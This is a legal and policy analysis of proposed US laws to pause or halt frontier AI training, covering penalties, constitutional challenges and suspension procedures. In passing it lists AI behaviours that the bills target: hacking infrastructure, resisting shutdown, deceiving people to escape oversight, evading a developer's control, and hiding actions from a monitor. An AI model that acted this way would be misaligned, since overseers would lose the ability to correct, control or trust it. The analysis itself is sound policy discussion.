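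According to the sponsors' release, "any person" who violates or circumvents the prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison. But Teknófilo reports that the bill reserves fines and prison for people who recklessly break specified provisions and are either decision-makers at chartered companies or outside those companies. People without decision-making roles would instead be banned from working in the AI industry for 10 years, with a right of review and possible exemptions for whistleblowers. The bill would also protect staff who report violations from retaliation.

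A company could lose its charter and have to surrender the assets and intellectual property connected with the violation, so that the government could eliminate the systems and equipment involved, though the company could appeal. The sponsors call this the corporate death penalty, but its effect would depend on the company. It would probably put Anthropic out of business, since advanced models are its business, while Google would still have its advertising business.

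The sponsors describe the prison term as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is only roughly right for the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the main law in that area.

| Law | Conduct | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Breaking specified provisions, as a decision-maker at a chartered company or as an outsider | Reckless | Up to 20 years |
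| Atomic Energy Act, on weapons | Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Atomic Energy Act, on licences | Holding nuclear material or a reactor without the required licence | Wilful | Up to 10 years, or up to life with intent to harm the US or help a foreign nation |
| Federal criminal code | Taking part in a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme | Wilful | Up to 20 years |

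The bill's maximum penalty is lower than the minimum for building an atomic weapon, and the same as the maximum for joining a terrorist power's weapons programme. But the prosecutor's task would be easier under the bill, because it would be enough that the accused ignored a risk, whereas the nuclear laws require them to have acted knowingly or wilfully.

The two laws also have a similar design. The Atomic Energy Act forbids private atomic weapons but lets companies run reactors under licence. The bill treats superintelligence like the weapon and other advanced AI like the reactor. The analogy is weakest during training, because an engineer building a licensed power reactor knows it will not turn out to be a bomb, while a developer training a large model cannot be sure it will not develop precursor traits.

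### How the bill would apply to three training runs

**A new frontier run.** Suppose that during the pause a company starts a run of 5×10^26 operations, about the size of Grok 4's, on 100,000 H100 chips. At the working speed used earlier, the run would take 145 days and would reach 10^25 operations, 2% of the total, after almost three days. If the law applied only from that point, the company could train legally until then but would have to stop there. According to the release, the penalties would also apply to anyone who attempts a violation, so the executives who approved the plan might be liable from the first day. After the pause, the same run would need a charter, a report of the company's plans and an evaluation of the model, and the company could not release the model without approval. If the finished model could automate AI research, possessing it would still be illegal.

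**Fine-tuning an older model.** Meta's largest Llama 3 model, whose weights anyone can download, took about 3.8×10^25 operations to train. A hospital that wanted it to summarise patients' notes might fine-tune it with 10^20 operations, which would take 69 hours on one rented H100 and cost about $235. This would be illegal during the pause, because the model is above the threshold and the exceptions don't cover medical notes. Whoever ordered the work could go to prison if a court found them reckless, because they would be outside any chartered company. The hospital could still give the unaltered model written instructions, since that doesn't change the weights. Under the EU's one-third test, the hospital could fine-tune the model without taking on any duties.

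A university laboratory that trains a model with 10^24 operations, for about $2.3 million, would fall below the threshold, so it would be unaffected by the pause and would need no charter. The secretary might later lower the threshold, but for now the laboratory's concern would be the precursor clause. If it trained the model on the genomes of viruses, and the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the ban would apply at any size. The university would then possess an illegal system, and the foundation that paid for it might have funded one. University lawyers would want tests for dangerous abilities before and after such a project, and some would probably advise against it.

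A company could also use the techniques that weaken any compute threshold to match a frontier model while staying under 10^25 operations. The precursor clause limits the gain from this, because a model with any of the listed abilities would be illegal however little compute the company used to train it.

### Whether the bill would outlaw existing AI

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the bill would make criminals of people who build and use AI that already exists. He cites the sponsors' own release, which describes today's models as able to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and to automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities correspond to traits on the list. He also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025.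 METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen writes that one can argue over whether this is "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier.

He adds that the text uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Yet Casar told reporters that the bill targets exactly that process, in which AI models build better versions of themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

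A defendant could argue that the capacity to automate "the process" of AI research means the capacity to automate all of it, from choosing the question to checking the result. Courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, so a judge might well accept that a model which only writes code and runs experiments lacks this trait. Many current models would then fall outside the automation trait, but the hacking trait could still cover them. A company's lawyers would also be unlikely to let it rely on an untested reading with 20 years in prison at stake. A defendant could also challenge the same wording as unconstitutionally vague.

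The sponsors do not appear to have answered Schlangen directly, but their case for the bill suggests that they would accept much of what he describes. Casar said in the release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities besides superintelligence, such as developing biochemical weapons or developing new AI without people. The word "halt" implies that some of this has already begun. On this view, the bill covers existing models because some are already dangerous, and their owners can comply by removing the ability under the department's supervision. Nuclear law similarly punishes people for having a weapon before anyone has used it.

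Some people who build these systems agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Asked about alarmism, Sanders said he would rather be called an alarmist than be a father or grandfather asleep at the wheel.

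These arguments support acting early, but they don't settle whether the list is well drafted. Schlangen is largely right about the text. The bill's name suggests a ban on something that does not exist yet, but the precursor clause would probably make some current products illegal unless their makers could remove abilities closely tied to the products' ordinary uses. Congress could fix part of this by counting AI research as a listed ability only if a model can carry it out from start to finish without people, or by giving existing models more than 30 days to comply.

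Other critics think that a pause would let foreign developers take the lead. The sponsors answer with a policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls, which would take time to have any effect. Teknófilo also reports a suspicion that such regulation could favour the largest companies. The pause gives this suspicion some support, because a company already selling a model when the law took effect could keep selling it, while a newcomer with a finished but unreleased model above the threshold would have to wait.

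### Status and prospects

In early December 2026, the Senate version was still before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version was still before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs under new numbers, and could change the text first.

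The bill's sponsors clearly intend to try to pass it. On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his plan to slow AI development without stopping it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar replied the same day that "Laws are better" than blog posts and pointed to the bill. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who introduced the House version with Casar, wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day. Democrats will control both houses in January, which helps the bill get a hearing.

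The bill would still be far from becoming law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, so some Republicans would have to support this one. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", and he could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, so the charter system would meet the same opposition as the ban. An executive order cannot stop Congress from passing a statute that contradicts it, but this one suggests what the president would sign.

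Casar seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In an interview released on November 11, he proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican votes. Such a bill could leave out the new department and perhaps the pause. It would need the definition that S. 5493 lacks. If it had no compute threshold, officials would have to find out what a company's models were doing inside its laboratories.

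## Constitutional objections to a US training ban

Developers would almost certainly challenge a training ban in court as soon as it became law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a good example to examine because it combines a pause on training above 10^25 operations with a ban on systems that have certain abilities. The pause would probably survive all the main constitutional challenges. The ban on systems with certain abilities is more vulnerable, chiefly because people could go to prison for misjudging whether a system is covered. The government might also have to compensate the owners of some models it made unusable.

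### Congress's power over commerce

Congress may legislate only where the Constitution gives it power, and for a training ban the natural source is its power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court reads this power to cover economic activity within one state if that activity, added up across the country, substantially affects interstate commerce. A company that sells access to its model nationwide has no real argument that its training falls outside this power. It is harder to justify applying the ban to a company that trains a model in its own Texas data centre, on chips it owns, and never lets an outsider use it.

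*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) probably settles even that case. Two Californian patients used marijuana that they grew at home or got free from local growers, as state law allowed. The Court held 6–3 that Congress could forbid this, because home-grown marijuana as a whole could affect the national market and an exemption would undermine the wider ban. An in-house model affects commerce more directly, since it does work the company would otherwise pay for. Exempting private runs would also make a training ban easy to evade.

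A challenger would rely on *United States v. Lopez* (1995), which struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. A university could argue that training a model purely for research is not one either. Justice Thomas, who dissented in *Raich*, suggested in 2021 that the reasoning in *Raich* may no longer hold. But a run above 10^25 operations is economic activity on almost any definition, because it uses tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing to produce something valuable. This is the weakest of the objections, and Congress could weaken it further by writing findings about the AI market into the statute.

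### Whether training is speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and parts of a training run look like speech. Engineers write the training program in a language other engineers can read, and people choose the data and decide how the finished model should behave. Chips then perform the computation that produces the weights. A ban on large runs forbids only this computation, so a First Amendment challenge would depend largely on whether courts treat it as expression.

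The relevant cases began with encryption. The State Department, applying its export rules, refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him because cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that the panel expressly did not rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a chip runs. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the two sides settled first.

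*Junger v. Daley* (2000) also protected encryption source code, but the Sixth Circuit said judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the publisher of a hacker magazine posted a program that unlocks DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the code was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted the program's effect on DVDs.

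Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code because, as Rozenshtein notes, even a skilled engineer cannot read them and they serve mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise compare weights to object code and think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, treat even sharing weights as conduct. A training ban is further from restricting speech than a ban on sharing weights, since everyone could still publish the algorithms and papers about them. The Spence test protects conduct, such as burning a flag, that conveys a particular message others are likely to understand, according to AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*. It would be hard for a training run to pass this test, since people outside a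 data centre would get no message from it.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, makes the best case for a First Amendment objection. Barthold argues that a company selecting training data and setting a model's goals exercises editorial control, as a newspaper editor does, and the Supreme Court protected editorial choices in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barthold also argues from the reader's side, using *Smith v. California* (1959). In that case, the Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for obscene books they didn't know they had, because booksellers who feared punishment would stock less and the public would have less to read. Barthold is writing about limits on model output, but a developer could argue that a limit on training has the same effect at an earlier stage.

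*Minneapolis Star* (1983) would help developers more. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publishers used. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large newspapers paid it. The Court objected both to singling out the press and to targeting a few publishers within it. A developer could argue that it needs computation as a newspaper needs paper and ink, and that a threshold of 10^25 operations similarly singles out the largest developers.

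The government could reasonably answer that Minnesota's tax placed a special burden on publishing, while a compute threshold applies to any kind of model. Lawfare notes that developers train models on many kinds of data, including Go moves and protein folding. A newspaper's size also had nothing to do with whether it was harmful, whereas lawmakers would choose a compute threshold because larger runs tend to produce more capable models. The government's answer would be weaker if Congress applied the threshold only to language models.

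Judges have decided little about AI and speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over her son's suicide, which followed conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds and was not ready to accept that the chatbot's words were speech. The case later settled. Barthold thinks the judge's reasoning is plainly wrong, and is probably right about the outputs, because people have a right to receive information regardless of who or what wrote it. But a right to read the output doesn't make every step in producing it speech. A city can enforce its fire code against a printing plant, for example. Training is probably best described as conduct that includes some expressive choices.

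### How a compute threshold would fare

If a court did apply the First Amendment, it would first decide whether the law is content-based, meaning that it restricts speech because of its topic or message. A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The government usually loses under this test. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

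The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the most useful recent guide. Congress had ordered the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The justices doubted that this requirement directly regulated expression, but they assumed that the First Amendment applied and unanimously upheld the law. They applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to keep Americans' personal data from China and TikTok could not have avoided the law by changing its speech. Similarly, a developer planning a run of 10^26 operations could not avoid a compute threshold by changing the opinions its model expresses.

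The older test for conduct with an expressive element comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. It has four parts:

1. Congress must have the power to pass the law.
2. The law must further an important interest.
3. The interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression.
4. The law must restrict expression no more than the interest requires.

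The commerce power satisfies the first part of the test. Preventing biological attacks, or the loss of control over powerful systems, is important enough to satisfy the second. To satisfy the third, the sponsors would have to justify the ban by dangers unrelated to ideas, such as models hacking power stations, rather than by a fear that models will spread bad political opinions. The Court upheld the *TikTok* law despite Congress's mixed motives because it found that Congress would have passed the law to address data collection alone.

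Developers would fight hardest over the evidence and the fourth part of the intermediate scrutiny test. They would point out that the public has used models trained with more than 10^25 operations since GPT-4 in 2023 without a catastrophe, so a ban at that level would stop many runs that are probably harmless. They would also propose testing or licensing as less restrictive alternatives. The government could reply that better algorithms make a run of 10^25 operations more powerful now than in 2023, and that a law can survive intermediate scrutiny without being the least restrictive option.

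Courts also give substantial deference to Congress's predictions, particularly about national security. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court did not require proof that China had already taken the data. But the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. That ruling relied heavily on the involvement of a foreign adversary, which a ban on American companies' training would lack, so Congress would need a better record of hearings and incidents. Congress held three years of hearings before it passed the law requiring cable companies to carry local channels, which the Court upheld in 1997.

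The government would probably win a constitutional challenge to a training ban. Its case would be stronger if the threshold were 10^26 operations rather than 10^25, and if it imposed a pause with a workable way to end it rather than a permanent ban.

### Rules about what a model may say or do

A law that looks at the model's behaviour instead of its size gets closer to regulating speech, although the result depends on the behaviour.

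| Rule | Likely treatment | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10^25 operations | Conduct, or intermediate scrutiny | Government |
| No model that can help make biological weapons | Possibly strict scrutiny | Government, with good evidence |
| No model that criticises the president | Strict scrutiny | Developer |
| No publication of training algorithms | Prior restraint | Developer, in nearly every case |

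The second row is difficult because officials would test for the ability by asking questions and reading the answers, and Mark and Scher think a court might well call such a test content-based. The government could still win under *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept the comparison more readily for biological weapons than for loss of control, which may seem too abstract.

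Most of the bill's six precursor traits concern actions, such as breaking into infrastructure or resisting shutdown. The trait closest to a rule about words is deceiving people to escape oversight. In *303 Creative* (2023), which Özden (2026) discusses in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, the Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create custom wedding websites with a message she disagreed with. An order to remove the deception trait differs because it would not force the owner to express anything. A law that told developers to train models to favour a political view would conflict directly with the ruling.

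Mark and Scher also warn that if the First Amendment protects AI development, an outright moratorium comes close to a prior restraint, an order forbidding speech in advance, which the government can rarely justify. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government would have had to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from printing a supposed recipe for a hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Developers' risk forecasts are less certain than the physics of that bomb, so a ban would be very hard to defend if courts treated training as fully protected speech. Licensing would be safer, and Mark and Scher expect courts to allow it if it comes with clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court.

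The disclosure duties that support a ban raise a separate speech problem, because the Constitution limits the government's power to compel companies to speak. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, though Jones Walker notes that they don't have to publish their weights or full datasets. xAI sued under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law, but the Institute for Law & AI reports that he saw "a distinct possibility" of xAI eventually winning on the First Amendment. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A duty to tell a regulator in confidence how many operations a training run will take should be easier to defend, because it covers a single technical fact and requires no public statement.

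### Halted runs, idle data centres and seized weights

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A developer who wins a takings claim usually gets money, and the ban stays in force. The cost of compensation could still be high enough to make Congress reconsider. Mark and Scher mention that the government might have to compensate developers for money already spent on a model.

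If the government takes possession of property, it nearly always has to pay. If it only restricts the owner's use, courts generally apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the investor's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In that case, New York City did not have to compensate a railway company for stopping it from building an office tower over Grand Central Terminal.

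A pause that halts a training run resembles the moratorium in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), which stopped landowners around Lake Tahoe from building for 32 months while planners wrote new rules. The Court held that a moratorium is not automatically a taking, but said that one lasting over a year might deserve special scepticism. The bill's pause would also give officials time to write rules, and it could last about 30 months if the new department worked at the same pace as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

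If the pause stopped a run the size of Grok 4's halfway through, the developer would already have spent about $245 million on computing, by Epoch AI's estimate. It would keep the half-trained weights, the code and the data, and could apply to resume once the pause ended. Much of the work would be out of date by then, but courts seldom treat the lost value of an unfinished project as a taking when the owner keeps everything that went into it.

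**Idle data centres.** Data centre owners would have an even weaker claim to compensation, because they could use the same chips to run existing models, train smaller ones or serve other customers. Even severe losses do not guarantee compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court awarded nothing to a brickyard owner who said that his land fell in value from $800,000 to $60,000 when Los Angeles banned brickmaking in his district. In *Lucas* (1992), the Court required compensation where a rule destroyed all the value of a piece of land, but added that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. Chips are personal property. Developers' best argument would be about what they expected when they invested, since the federal government has spent years urging them to build.

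The TikTok litigation supports the same conclusion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the appeals court in Washington rejected all of the challengers' constitutional claims, including a takings claim that failed because the law left the company free to sell its assets.

Owners have a much better claim to compensation if officials seize or destroy their weights, at least for models they trained lawfully before the ban. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to the government, 47% in one year, was a taking. It also held that personal property deserves the same protection from seizure as land. The Court had already recognised trade secrets as property in 1984, and secret weights would probably qualify. The government would almost certainly have to pay if it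 took a company's weights for its own use.

It is less clear whether the government could destroy a model's weights without compensating the owner. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, which Sen. Bernie Sanders' office wrote before the bill's introduction, calls for officials to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down ornamental cedar trees without paying for them, because they carried a disease that ruined the fruit and leaves of nearby apple trees. The government would argue that a dangerous model is like an infected tree, and the owner would reply that weights on a disconnected drive don't harm anyone. Officials could avoid much of this dispute by letting the owner keep the weights offline, because in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) the Court denied compensation to traders who were banned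 from selling eagle feathers but allowed to keep them.

A developer whose property was forfeited for breaking the ban would have almost no takings claim, because forfeiture for an offence is not normally a taking. But the Eighth Amendment's prohibition on excessive fines would limit what the government could confiscate. In 1998 the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a traveller who had failed to report that he was taking it abroad, because the forfeiture was grossly disproportionate to the offence. A developer could raise the same objection if the government confiscated a billion-dollar data centre over one small fine-tuning job.

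Due process also entitles an owner to notice and a hearing, usually before the government acts. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a later hearing in a real emergency, as they have when officials seized diseased food. The bill's 30-day deadline for disabling a system leaves time for at least a short hearing first, so officials would struggle to justify skipping it.

### Vague crimes

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors decide for themselves what counts as a violation. Courts are stricter when the penalty is prison and more lenient when a law regulates businesses, which can get legal advice. They are also more likely to uphold a borderline law if it punishes only those who acted knowingly or recklessly.

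The compute threshold should easily survive a vagueness challenge, because a developer can calculate a run's expected operations before starting and compare them with the 10^25 limit. The statute or a regulation could settle unclear cases, such as whether to count failed runs or computation repeated after a hardware fault. A developer who honestly expected 9.8×10^24 operations and ended at 1.01×10^25 would also have a good argument that it wasn't reckless.

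The precursor clause is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing rule for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and then guess how risky it was. If a prosecutor could rely only on the bill's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence, the accused would have to predict how a technology that doesn't exist might be developed, which seems even more speculative than the judgment required in *Johnson*.

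If the list of six traits is complete, much of the clause should survive a vagueness challenge. A court would then examine an actual system for a named ability, and *Johnson* distinguished laws that apply a loose standard to real conduct from the one it struck down. *Humanitarian Law Project* also rejected a vagueness challenge to words such as "training" and "expert advice", because they clearly covered what the plaintiffs wanted to do. A company whose model had broken into a power station's network would likewise struggle to argue that the hacking trait was unclear.

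The first trait is the most open to a vagueness challenge, because the bill doesn't define how much a system must speed up AI research to "greatly accelerate" it. One company might count lines of code and another the months between models, so two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same system, and their executives would risk prison. The challenge has a reasonable chance of success, perhaps the best of any against the bill's text. Congress could fix the phrase by specifying a test and a score, or by letting the department designate a system first and punishing only those who kept using it. It could also state that the pause remains in force if a court strikes down the precursor clause.

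Schlangen objects more broadly, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is a fair objection to the policy, but it doesn't make the bill unconstitutional, since the law against possessing atomic weapons also applies before any harm is done.

### Letting an official move the threshold

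Only Congress can make federal law, but it can let an official fill in the details if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the official. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for breaking this rule only in 1935. The bill raises the issue because the secretary of the new department would adjust the compute threshold every year. If the secretary lowered it from 10^25 to 10^24 operations, a previously lawful university training run costing around $2 million could become a crime.

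*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the latest leading case. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect money from telephone companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. The challengers argued that, because Congress set no maximum, the Commission had an unlimited power to tax. The Court upheld the scheme by 6 to 3 because the statute required contributions "sufficient" to support the programme, which barred the Commission from collecting too little or too much, and described whom the money should help. By the same reasoning, Congress presumably would not have to set a numerical compute threshold in a statute banning large training runs.

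There is also a close precedent for letting an official decide what counts as a crime. *Touby v. United States* (1991) concerned a law that let the attorney general temporarily add a drug to the list of controlled substances, which made manufacturing it a federal offence. The Court unanimously upheld this power because the attorney general had to find an imminent hazard to public safety, consider specified factors and give 30 days' notice.

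A bare instruction to "adjust" the threshold would be riskier than either law. The secretary could lower it out of caution or raise it to help American companies, and a challenger would argue that Congress had left the basic choice to one person. Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research* and want a stricter rule, and two more might join them to form a majority if the law is carelessly drafted. Congress could fix this in a sentence or two by telling the secretary to set the threshold at the highest level that still covers runs likely to produce the listed dangerous abilities, after considering test results and gains in efficiency. It could also confine the threshold to a range, such as 10^24 to 10^26 operations.

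The rule that ends the pause should raise few constitutional problems. Since the early nineteenth century, the Court has let Congress make a law start or stop when the executive finds that some event has happened. The legal risk would be greater if the threshold automatically followed a private group's estimates. *Consumers' Research* allowed a private body to calculate figures because the Commission could reject them, so the secretary should likewise take advice from scientists but approve the final number.

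With such a principle in the text, the delegation challenge would probably fail. A clear grant of power would also satisfy the major questions doctrine, which is a bigger obstacle for a president acting under older statutes. Developers could still challenge each new threshold as arbitrary. Mark and Scher note that an agency must explain its choice and consider the important aspects of the problem, and that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of the statute it administers. A secretary who lowered the threshold tenfold without evidence might lose that case even though Congress could constitutionally delegate the decision.

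## US bills that would let officials stop a training run

A flat ban would stop many training runs that would have turned out harmless, and developers would base much of their constitutional challenge on those runs. Congress could instead let an official halt a particular run after finding it dangerous. The most detailed proposal is Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill that Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July 2026. It would allow the secretary of commerce to suspend or restrict a company's development, release or in-house use of a frontier model. Until the secretary issued such an order, the company could train models of any size.

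### Which runs the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, so moving computation into reinforcement learning wouldn't keep a developer under the threshold. Unlike the EU's rules, the definition doesn't mention computation used to generate synthetic data.

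The bill does not make clear whether the secretary could suspend a new run before it passes 10^26 operations. A court would probably allow it, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and because the power to suspend "development" would be much weaker if officials had to wait until the run passed that threshold. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 29 days to pass it on 100,000 H100 chips. But the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which suggests that officials would have to wait. Congress could settle the matter by mentioning planned runs.

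Regulation could raise the threshold, but only Congress could lower it. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would review the threshold at least every two years, aiming to cover all the models that pose catastrophic risk and no others. The under secretary would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but could not lower it in response. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, those models fell below the threshold and, however dangerous they were, the secretary could not have suspended them under Section 8.

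### Finding an imminent catastrophic risk

To issue a full order, the secretary would have to find that a developer's work on a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

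- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may be easier to meet than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. On that reading, the secretary could halt a run because the finished model might well escape its developer's control next year. Developers would reply that this makes "imminent" meaningless, since nearly every risk worth regulating is present in that sense. They have the stronger argument about ordinary English, but a court would start from the bill's definition.

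Evidence of risk is harder to get during training than after it. Officials could test partly trained versions of the model or point to what the company's previous model did. They could also cite poor security, because someone could steal the weights and the definition covers risks from storing a model. But they would depend heavily on reports from companies and auditors, because the bill does not appear to let the Commerce Department subpoena documents.

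### How an order would proceed

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Before the order, the company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the secretary decided there was no time for that, the order would have to come with a written explanation, and the company would promptly get a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

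Suppose the Commerce Department serves a provisional order on March 1 and the company waits as long as it can before asking for a hearing.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The provisional order takes effect |
| March 11 | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
| April 10 | Last day for the secretary to decide the matter after the hearing |
| April 14 | The secretary issues a final order, and the company can sue |
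| April 15 | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
| July 13 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it |

A company that asked for a hearing on March 2 could get the provisional order to expire earlier, on April 8, because the order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the secretary's decision, whichever comes first. At the hearing, the Commerce Department would have to share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the secretary, who issued the order, could choose the hearing officer and so would largely control the first review.

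A final order would require a written statement of the facts and reasons. If the secretary had published methods for assessing such risks, officials would also have to apply them to the case. The order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding based on the current facts. The secretary would have to lift an order once the risk was no longer imminent or the company had met its conditions, and answer within 14 days any request to lift it.

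**Court review.** No court could review the evidence for a provisional order until there was a final order. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, a company might lose 45 days without a judge considering whether the order was justified. The bill still allows claims that Section 8, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether a company could argue at this stage that a particular order violated its rights.

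The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a timetable within 10 days. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a standard that generally favours the government when officials have explained their reasoning. A company that ignored a final order could not later defend itself by arguing that the order was invalid.

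### Penalties and who must obey

Breaking an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. That would do little to deter the largest developers. Anthropic, for example, spent an average of about $109 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The criminal penalties are a better deterrent, because anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

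An order would bind the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and helped the company break it. A cloud company that knowingly kept supplying chips for a suspended run could therefore be in violation too. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, apparently regardless of size. This would restrict distillation by the developer or anyone working with it, but an unrelated rival could still train on the model's public outputs.

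### Closing off other federal powers

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed on that ground by any other route would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department used export rules against Anthropic, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the country had no clear answer about who should decide to stop a model, or on what evidence. Section 8 would settle both questions, but it would also remove options. The clause protects only frontier models, so a president who feared a catastrophe from a model trained with 9×10^25 operations could still act. Above 10^26 operations, the president would have to go through the secretary or rely mainly on another ground, such as espionage.

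A later Congress could still ban large training runs despite the clause. But under the clause, courts are not to read any other law as authorising such restrictions unless that law expressly mentions Section 8, so developers could use it to challenge a ban that doesn't. The drafter of a later ban should therefore mention Section 8 expressly.

### Two bills that would not halt training

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". An incident qualifies if a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, or if a model sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides what it is doing from a monitor. This threshold is lower than the FRONTIER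 Act's in that no one's life has to be at risk, but officials could act only after an incident.

An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Before releasing a model, developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over their code, training data and weights.

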